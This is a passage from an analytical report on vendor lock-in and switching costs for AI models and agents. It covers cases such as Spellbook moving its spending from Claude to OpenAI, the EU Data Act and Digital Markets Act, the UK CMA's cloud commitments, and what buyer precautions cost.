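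These changes show that an early lead gives little protection, but they don't show how often a company drops one coding agent for another. Cledara's averages could change this way even if every customer kept its ChatGPT subscription and spent more on Claude. The most useful figure would be the share of an agent's business customers that stop using it within a year, counted separately for small and large companies. Few published figures come close to measuring that.

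In October 2026, Meta and Microsoft wanted their employees to stop using Claude so that the companies would rely less on outside AI (Hale, 2026, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*). Both companies have their own AI products and unusually skilled engineers, so they are better placed than most companies to switch. Management had to step in, which suggests that many employees would have kept using Claude if left to choose.

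Coding tools are a poor guide to how agents such as Claude Tag lock customers in, because with these agents less of the useful information is in files the customer controls. After months of conversation, a sales team's agent may have stored which clients dislike phone calls. A rival agent used alongside it won't have that information unless someone has written it down elsewhere.

### Established software companies

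AI companies that sell workplace products have to compete with existing workplace suppliers. Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal in October 2026, with more than 20 skills for reviewing contracts and other legal work in Word and elsewhere (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant*). Microsoft was the fourth large AI company to enter the legal market in five months. Competition among the four should keep early prices low, but the two-period model predicts low early prices whether or not lock-in follows.

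Microsoft has an advantage because lawyers already write contracts in Word. A firm with 100 lawyers would pay $24,000 a year for Claude Team seats at $20 a month each. The firm already pays for Microsoft 365, which includes some Copilot features, so Claude has to be worth at least $24,000 a year more than what the firm already has.

If Microsoft wins customers this way, those customers will have added an agent to the email, files and spreadsheets that already made Microsoft hard to leave. Agents could therefore increase lock-in even if OpenAI and Anthropic never build strong moats of their own.

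Agents can also help customers leave other software. YipitData's *Who’s Winning and Losing as Anthropic Scales?* found that sellers of narrow workplace tools, such as the polling app Polly, were losing a disproportionate number of customers among heavy users of Anthropic's products in early 2026. These customers could use Claude to automate the work or build a replacement. Companies that sell software infrastructure to programmers, such as the database maker MongoDB, gained customers in the same group. The tools that lost customers were mostly simple ones that had never been as hard to leave as Microsoft 365 or a customised Salesforce system.

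### When a supplier enters its customer's market

AI companies that sell finished products often compete with businesses that buy their models. For example, the design software company Figma withdrew from the launch of Claude Design in April 2026 after learning that the product would compete with its own, according to Shopifreaks.

The most telling case is Spellbook, a Canadian company whose software reviews contracts inside Word. In the summer of 2026 it was reviewing about 530,000 contracts a month, mostly with Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude*. It used about 15 configurations of Claude agents for contract review alone. One of its engineers said Anthropic had often been far ahead of its rivals, so he had "pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket".

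By then Anthropic had entered the same market. At the end of January it had released a legal plugin for Cowork that could review contracts and flag risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described the plugin as a warning to companies that added little to the underlying models. Claude for Legal followed in May. According to Sacra, Forbes reported in November that Spellbook had since moved much of its model spending to OpenAI.

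Spellbook could move because it had kept control of the important parts of its product. Its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, said that most of the value it added was "in the harness that goes around the models", meaning the software that controls them. It had tried fine-tuning and given up on it. It measured how many of each model's suggestions lawyers accepted, so it could compare a new model with the old one. It also promised its customers zero data retention, which Managed Agents doesn't offer, so it had good reason to run its own agents. Most makers of legal AI can work with several models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*.

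It is less clear that Spellbook moved to punish Anthropic. OpenAI had cut its prices in September and its Astra model had impressed users. CodeRabbit also moved most of its spending to OpenAI, though no legal product was involved. OpenAI was an odd choice if Spellbook wanted a supplier that would stay out of its market, because in September OpenAI had released a version of Astra for legal work, which it offers to law firms as well as to legal software companies (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026).

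Anthropic's entry didn't seem to hurt Spellbook's sales at first. Stevenson told Asplund, in *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*, that the company booked about 200 demonstrations a week in December and 450 a week after the news of Anthropic's legal product. He thought lawyers tried Claude and then wanted something more specialised. He also credited Spellbook's Word add-in, because lawyers are reluctant to open a new program. That advantage has since shrunk, because Claude can now make tracked changes in Word too. Spellbook acknowledges this on its website but argues that Claude still lacks ready-made review rules and data on typical contract terms.

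Spellbook was buying model access, so its move mostly confirms that model access is easy to replace when a customer has prepared. It is little evidence of how easily a law firm could switch after adopting Claude for Legal, filling it with its own review rules and training 100 lawyers to use it. Losing some of Spellbook's spending could even be worthwhile for Anthropic if law firms that buy directly spend more and stay longer.

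Larger customers could do Anthropic more damage by leaving. Its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, or roughly $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring its customers. Mohiuddin, an Anthropic executive, told Semafor that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor", two coding products that use outside models. The executive also said the company wasn't trying to replace its customers' markets.

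Suppliers can also leave. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plan to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). Two weeks earlier SpaceX, which owns the rival Grok models, had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker. A company whose programmers want to use OpenAI's models in Cursor would have to give up one of them. A workplace tool that offers many companies' models therefore protects a customer only while those companies are willing to sell to the tool's owner.

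## What can laws, open standards and buyers do to keep switching possible?

Laws have made it cheaper to take data out of a cloud, but customers still have to do the engineering, which is most of the cost of moving. The EU's Data Act probably covers AI models that businesses reach through an API, and it should help most with long contracts and with getting back what an agent has stored. Buyers can protect themselves further by maintaining their own tests and keeping a second supplier ready. This costs about the same whatever the size of an application's bill, so it is mainly worthwhile for applications with large bills.

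### What the EU Data Act requires

The Data Act's switching rules took effect on 12 September 2025 and apply to all three layers of cloud computing, from rented machines to finished software, according to the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026). The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that coverage depends on where the customer is. An American provider has to follow the rules for a French customer, but a British customer gets no rights from them.

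A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then keep the service running and give reasonable help during a transition of up to 30 days. The transition can last up to seven months if the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, and the customer can also choose a longer period. Afterwards the customer has at least another 30 days to collect its data, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. An ordinary exit therefore takes about three months from notice. Voss estimated that moving 50 applications would take 8 to 12 months, so a large customer has to do much of the work before it gives notice or ask for a longer transition.

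Since January 2024, EU law has barred providers from charging more for switching than it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they can't charge for it at all. The ban doesn't cover ordinary service fees or penalties for ending a contract early, which the official text on EUR-Lex excludes from "switching charges". Providers can also keep charging at cost when a customer uses two clouds in parallel, because that customer may send data out every day, while one who leaves sends it once. The 2027 ban therefore won't help the company that spends $92,000 a year sending data to a rival's analysis tools. If its provider's cost were a fifth of the list price, limiting the charge to cost would reduce its bill to about $18,000.

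The exception for early termination matters most to customers with committed-spend agreements. They can now leave mid-contract, but the provider may charge "proportionate early termination penalties", according to Deloitte Legal, and the law firm RPC says the EU has offered no guidance on what is proportionate. Suppose a company signs a three-year contract at a 10% discount, paying $9 million a year instead of $10 million, and leaves after the first year. If the provider takes back the discount, the company owes $1 million. If the provider demands the remaining payments, the company owes $18 million and gains nothing from the right to leave. A buyer can avoid a dispute by having the penalty written into the contract.

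The strongest technical duty applies to rented machines, which were already the easiest layer to move. Their providers have to help the customer reach "functional equivalence", roughly a comparable result from the same input on the new service. Sellers of managed services and finished software only have to offer open interfaces, export data in a common machine-readable format, and follow any standards the EU lists. No provider has to rebuild a customer's system at the new supplier.

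If the online shop left AWS, it could export its orders from DynamoDB. It could probably take its permission rules too, because the European Commission counts settings and access rights among the "digital assets" that customers may take with them. But the rules would still be in AWS's own language, and the shop's engineers would have to rewrite every database query.

Common standards could reduce that work. Once the EU lists a standard, providers of managed services and software have at least 12 months to make their products compatible. In January 2026, the Commission said it still had to survey existing standards and then adopt a legal act to create the list.

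### Does the Data Act cover AI models and agents?

Whether the EU Data Act's switching rules cover an AI service depends on whether customers get on-demand access to "configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources" that they can start using with little help from the provider. Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that an AI API sold to businesses by the token fits this definition, because the customer is in substance buying computing. Consumer chatbots probably don't fit. Under the Commission's guidance, people who stream music use something that a computing service makes possible, not the service itself, and Gauci thinks the same is true of people who ask a chatbot for answers. Business chatbots, where administrators manage workspaces and permissions, come closer.

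Global Relay reads the definition more narrowly and thinks services that customers can't set up themselves are less likely to count. That reading would still include most AI APIs, since a developer can open an account without talking to anyone, but it might exclude an agent that the supplier's engineers install. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

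Assuming Gauci is right about scope, the table shows how the main articles would apply to three things an AI customer might want to take to another provider.

| Rule | AI API | Fine-tuned closed model | Agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8): which services count | Probably, if businesses pay by use | Probably, as part of the API | Probably in business products, probably not in consumer chat |
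| Article 25: notice and export | Stored prompts, files and conversations | The training examples, but probably not the tuned model | The notes, apart from any trade secrets of the supplier |
| Article 29: charges | No exit charge from January 2027 | The same | The same |
| Article 30: technical duties | Open interface and a common export format | The same, for the examples | The same, but another agent may not use the notes well |
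| Article 31: lighter rules | Only if the supplier built most features for one customer | Unlikely for a standard tuning service | Possible for an agent built for one customer |

The tuned model is the clearest gap. Exportable data excludes anything protected by the supplier's intellectual property or trade secrets, and a tuned closed model consists mostly of the supplier's own parameters. A customer who tunes an open-weight model on a rented service may be in a different position, because "digital assets" are things the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider, and a public licence could grant that right.

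Customers have a better claim to agent memory. The Act's switching rules define exportable data to include output data that the customer's use generates directly or indirectly, and an agent's notes on which clients dislike phone calls seem to fit that definition. Gauci says that the Act gives no access to model outputs as such, citing a passage that excludes information derived by proprietary algorithms, but the switching rules have their own definition of exportable data.

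The ban on exit charges will hardly matter for AI. The support assistant's 10 million documents come to about 20 gigabytes of text, which Azure would transfer out for free under its ordinary monthly allowance. The right to leave on two months' notice matters more. Customers who pay as they go can already stop at any time, but the right could help EU companies that sign multi-year commitments of the kind Anthropic has been promoting, depending on how large a penalty for leaving early counts as proportionate. The switching rules cover customers who leave suppliers, so they offer little to a customer whose supplier withdraws a model or stops selling to it, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

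### The proposed amendments

In November 2025, two months after the rules took effect, the Commission proposed to relax them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under certain conditions, it would bring lighter rules for custom-made services and exemptions for small and medium-sized providers, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The start-up association France Digitale had asked for more, arguing in *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) that software companies independent of the cloud providers should fall outside the Act altogether.

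EU governments agreed on their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An April draft from the Council's presidency limited the relief for customised services to contracts signed before 12 September 2025 and kept the limits on switching charges even for those contracts.

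The exemptions help small sellers, since compliance costs weigh more on a ten-person software company than on Microsoft, and small sellers give customers more suppliers to switch to. But a law firm that stores its review rules with a small legal AI company could then have fewer rights to take them out than a Microsoft customer would. This would change little for standard AI APIs from large suppliers.

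### Why Britain accepted commitments instead

After its 2025 investigation, the CMA could have moved towards giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would have let it impose binding rules. Instead, it accepted voluntary commitments, listed in its *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026). Both companies agreed to let British customers take their data out for free over 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, even if the customer leaves only one service. They will charge customers who use several clouds in parallel no more than cost, and write these terms into contracts. They are also connecting their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and AWS's connection service includes a free allowance.

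The CMA's main reason was speed. A formal investigation can take nine months, and imposing any rules takes a separate legal process afterwards. The government had also asked it to act proportionately and support growth. The CMA preferred to use its formal powers on Microsoft's business software, where Microsoft's licence terms hold back rival clouds and the CMA had "not identified material progress". It kept the option of returning to formal action on cloud. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part in the decision.

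Much of the case against the decision is in the CMA's own paper, where the regulator concedes that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen" and that managing applications across clouds is still too hard. Several of the commitments repeat what EU law already required. Microsoft had capped its standard charges for parallel users at cost in September 2025, when the Data Act took effect, and AWS had published the data formats of its 200 or more services because of the Act. The longer free period is new, but a large move can outlast it, and transfer fees are a small part of the cost of moving.

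The CMA probably lost little on transfer fees by avoiding a formal process, because EU law had already pushed Amazon and Microsoft to cut them. It may have lost more on technical improvements, because the companies chose which ones to offer, and neither offered to make its managed services interchangeable with a rival's.

The CMA's board planned to review progress after six months, around the end of September 2026, and both companies promised to give it figures on how many customers use the new terms. The most informative figure would be how many customers who use more than one provider in parallel take up the terms, since so few British customers change provider.

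The Microsoft investigation has moved faster. It began in May 2026 and covers software that more than a million British organisations use, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). In October the CMA proposed designating Microsoft with Strategic Market Status, and it published the responses on 2 December. It is considering action on bundling and on access for other developers, according to *CMA proposes Strategic Market Status designation for Microsoft* (Telecompaper, 2026). Those developers could include companies whose products compete with Microsoft's Copilot. But a designation doesn't change any contract by itself. Any binding rule on Microsoft's licences will come in 2027 at the earliest, well over a year after the CMA found that they weakened competition.

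### The EU names AWS and Azure as gatekeepers

On 8 December 2026 the EU brought AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, its law for the largest online platforms, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). They are the first cloud services it has named as "gatekeepers". The companies have until June 2027 to comply and face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they don't, according to Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (2026).

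Cloud providers had not been covered by the law because it normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Cloud providers sell mostly through company contracts, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission therefore used its power to investigate companies below the thresholds, and opened the cases in November 2025. In June 2026 it told both companies its preliminary view that they had held a leading position for nearly two decades, that proprietary features make it hard for customers to switch, and that heavy investment in AI services is strengthening their position and making switching harder.

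Two rules in the Digital Markets Act apply most directly. One forbids a gatekeeper from restricting customers' ability to switch between software they access through its service. Kirkwood thinks the Commission could use this rule to unbundle a cloud provider's software. The other rule requires continuous, real-time data portability, and it might do more than the Data Act to help a company that keeps its data on Azure and analyses it elsewhere.

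The objection to the designation is that lawmakers wrote few of the Act's other rules with cloud computing in mind. The Commission designated the companies before finishing its third investigation, which is still examining whether the Act can deal with unfair practices in the cloud. But waiting would have delayed the two useful rules. The decision covers AWS and Azure, but not the APIs that OpenAI and Anthropic sell directly.

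### Which measures changed what cloud companies did?

Legal deadlines led cloud providers to change their data transfer fees. AWS's British list price for sending data out had not changed for years, and Microsoft introduced its cap on fees for customers who use its cloud in parallel with others in the month that the EU's Data Act took effect. Both companies then offered similar terms in Britain, so the EU's rules also helped British customers, whom they didn't cover.

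The change still came late for competition between clouds, because Microsoft and AWS already held most of the British and European market for rented machines. The response to Microsoft's bundling of Teams was also slow. Slack complained in 2020, and the Commission accepted Microsoft's binding commitments in 2025, which left enough time for a company to move all its internal discussions into Teams.

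Rules on fees and notice periods help even if they come late, because they apply to the next bill or contract. A rule on interfaces does much less for applications already written for a proprietary interface. The rule that made American toll-free numbers portable avoided this problem because most of the barrier to switching carriers disappeared the day it took effect. The closest equivalent in cloud computing is Amazon's S3 storage interface, which rivals copied without a regulator's order.

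Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. The Model Context Protocol already covers connections to other programs, but no standard for an agent's memory, instructions and permissions is as well established. Such a standard would be easy to adopt while customers have only months of material to convert.

### What buyers can do and what it costs

Buyers can take precautions without waiting for regulators. The support assistant, with its $12,000 monthly bill and $36,000 switching cost, gives a rough idea of what the main ones cost. These estimates again assume engineers cost $800 a day.

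| Precaution | Cost | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buy through an aggregator | $7,920 a year in fees | Up to 6 fewer days of work per move, worth $4,800 |
| Write 110 test questions | About $5,500 once | A way to compare any model with the current one |
| Keep a second model fully ready | $32,000 at first, then $17,600 a year | A move that costs $4,000 instead of $36,000 |
| Avoid long commitments | A discount of around 15% | Freedom to take a better offer |

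The aggregator is the easiest precaution and the least valuable here. OpenRouter's 5.5% fee costs the company $660 a month, and the service saves work only on request formats and tool definitions. At that rate, the company would have to change supplier more than once a year to come out ahead. Discounts can reverse the result. If OpenAI's half-price offer for customers of intermediaries applied to the assistant's whole bill, the company would pay about $6,300 a month, including the fee. But OpenAI can end that offer, and the aggregator can raise its fee. A company that builds its own gateway avoids the fee but has to maintain the gateway.

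Tests are the best value, because the company needs them anyway when its supplier withdraws a model. Tursio built a set of 110 test questions for this. If each question takes half an hour to write and check, the set costs about $5,500. Running it 50 times, to separate real changes from chance, would cost about $66 in tokens at the assistant's prices. Marking the answers would cost far more than the tokens. The company should keep the questions in its own files, since a supplier can close its testing tools, as OpenAI did.

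Keeping a second model fully ready means doing almost the whole move in advance, for $32,000, and then repeating the prompt repairs and tests each year. This is too expensive for the support assistant, since the yearly upkeep is 12% of its bill. An application with ten times the traffic needs about the same work, so the upkeep is 1.2% of its bill, and a 5% discount won by credibly threatening to leave would save it $72,000 a year. Smaller customers can do part of the work by sending 5% of requests to a rival, which costs about $8,800 to set up and lowers the cost of a full move to roughly $27,000.

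An open-weight model is a good choice for the second model, because no single supplier can withdraw it. Verint's experience suggests that it need not be worse or more expensive than an older closed model. The company should rent it by the token, because a dedicated machine costs money even when idle. An AWS machine at $39.80 an hour costs about $349,000 a year, and one at a tenth of that price would still cost about $35,000.

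Whether to accept a discount in return for a commitment depends on how likely a much better offer is. Suppose a company uses tokens with a list price of $10 million a year and can pay $8.5 million by committing for one year at a 15% discount. If a rival appeared halfway through the year, its price would have to be more than 30% below the list price for the company to regret committing, ignoring the cost of switching. For a three-year commitment at the same discount, with the rival appearing after the first year, the figure is about 23%. OpenAI advertised its September 2026 models at half the price per token, so cuts of that size happen. One-year commitments are therefore easier to justify than three-year ones, unless the longer contract comes with a much larger discount or a low exit penalty.

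For agents, the cheapest precaution is a contract term that gives the customer its agent's memory, instructions and logs in a usable format. The customer is best placed to ask for this before signing, while several suppliers still want its business. Copying the memory out by hand is poor value. In the earlier example of 200 people who share an agent across 24 Slack channels, moving the memory to a rival cost $9,600. Having someone in each channel spend an hour a month copying out the agent's notes would cost $14,400 a year.

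Logs are worth keeping even if another agent can't use the notes. They record which tasks staff gave the old agent and, where people replied with corrections, what it got wrong. A company can turn those exchanges into test questions for the next agent, and might then learn which tasks need checking before 200 people have to find out by using it.
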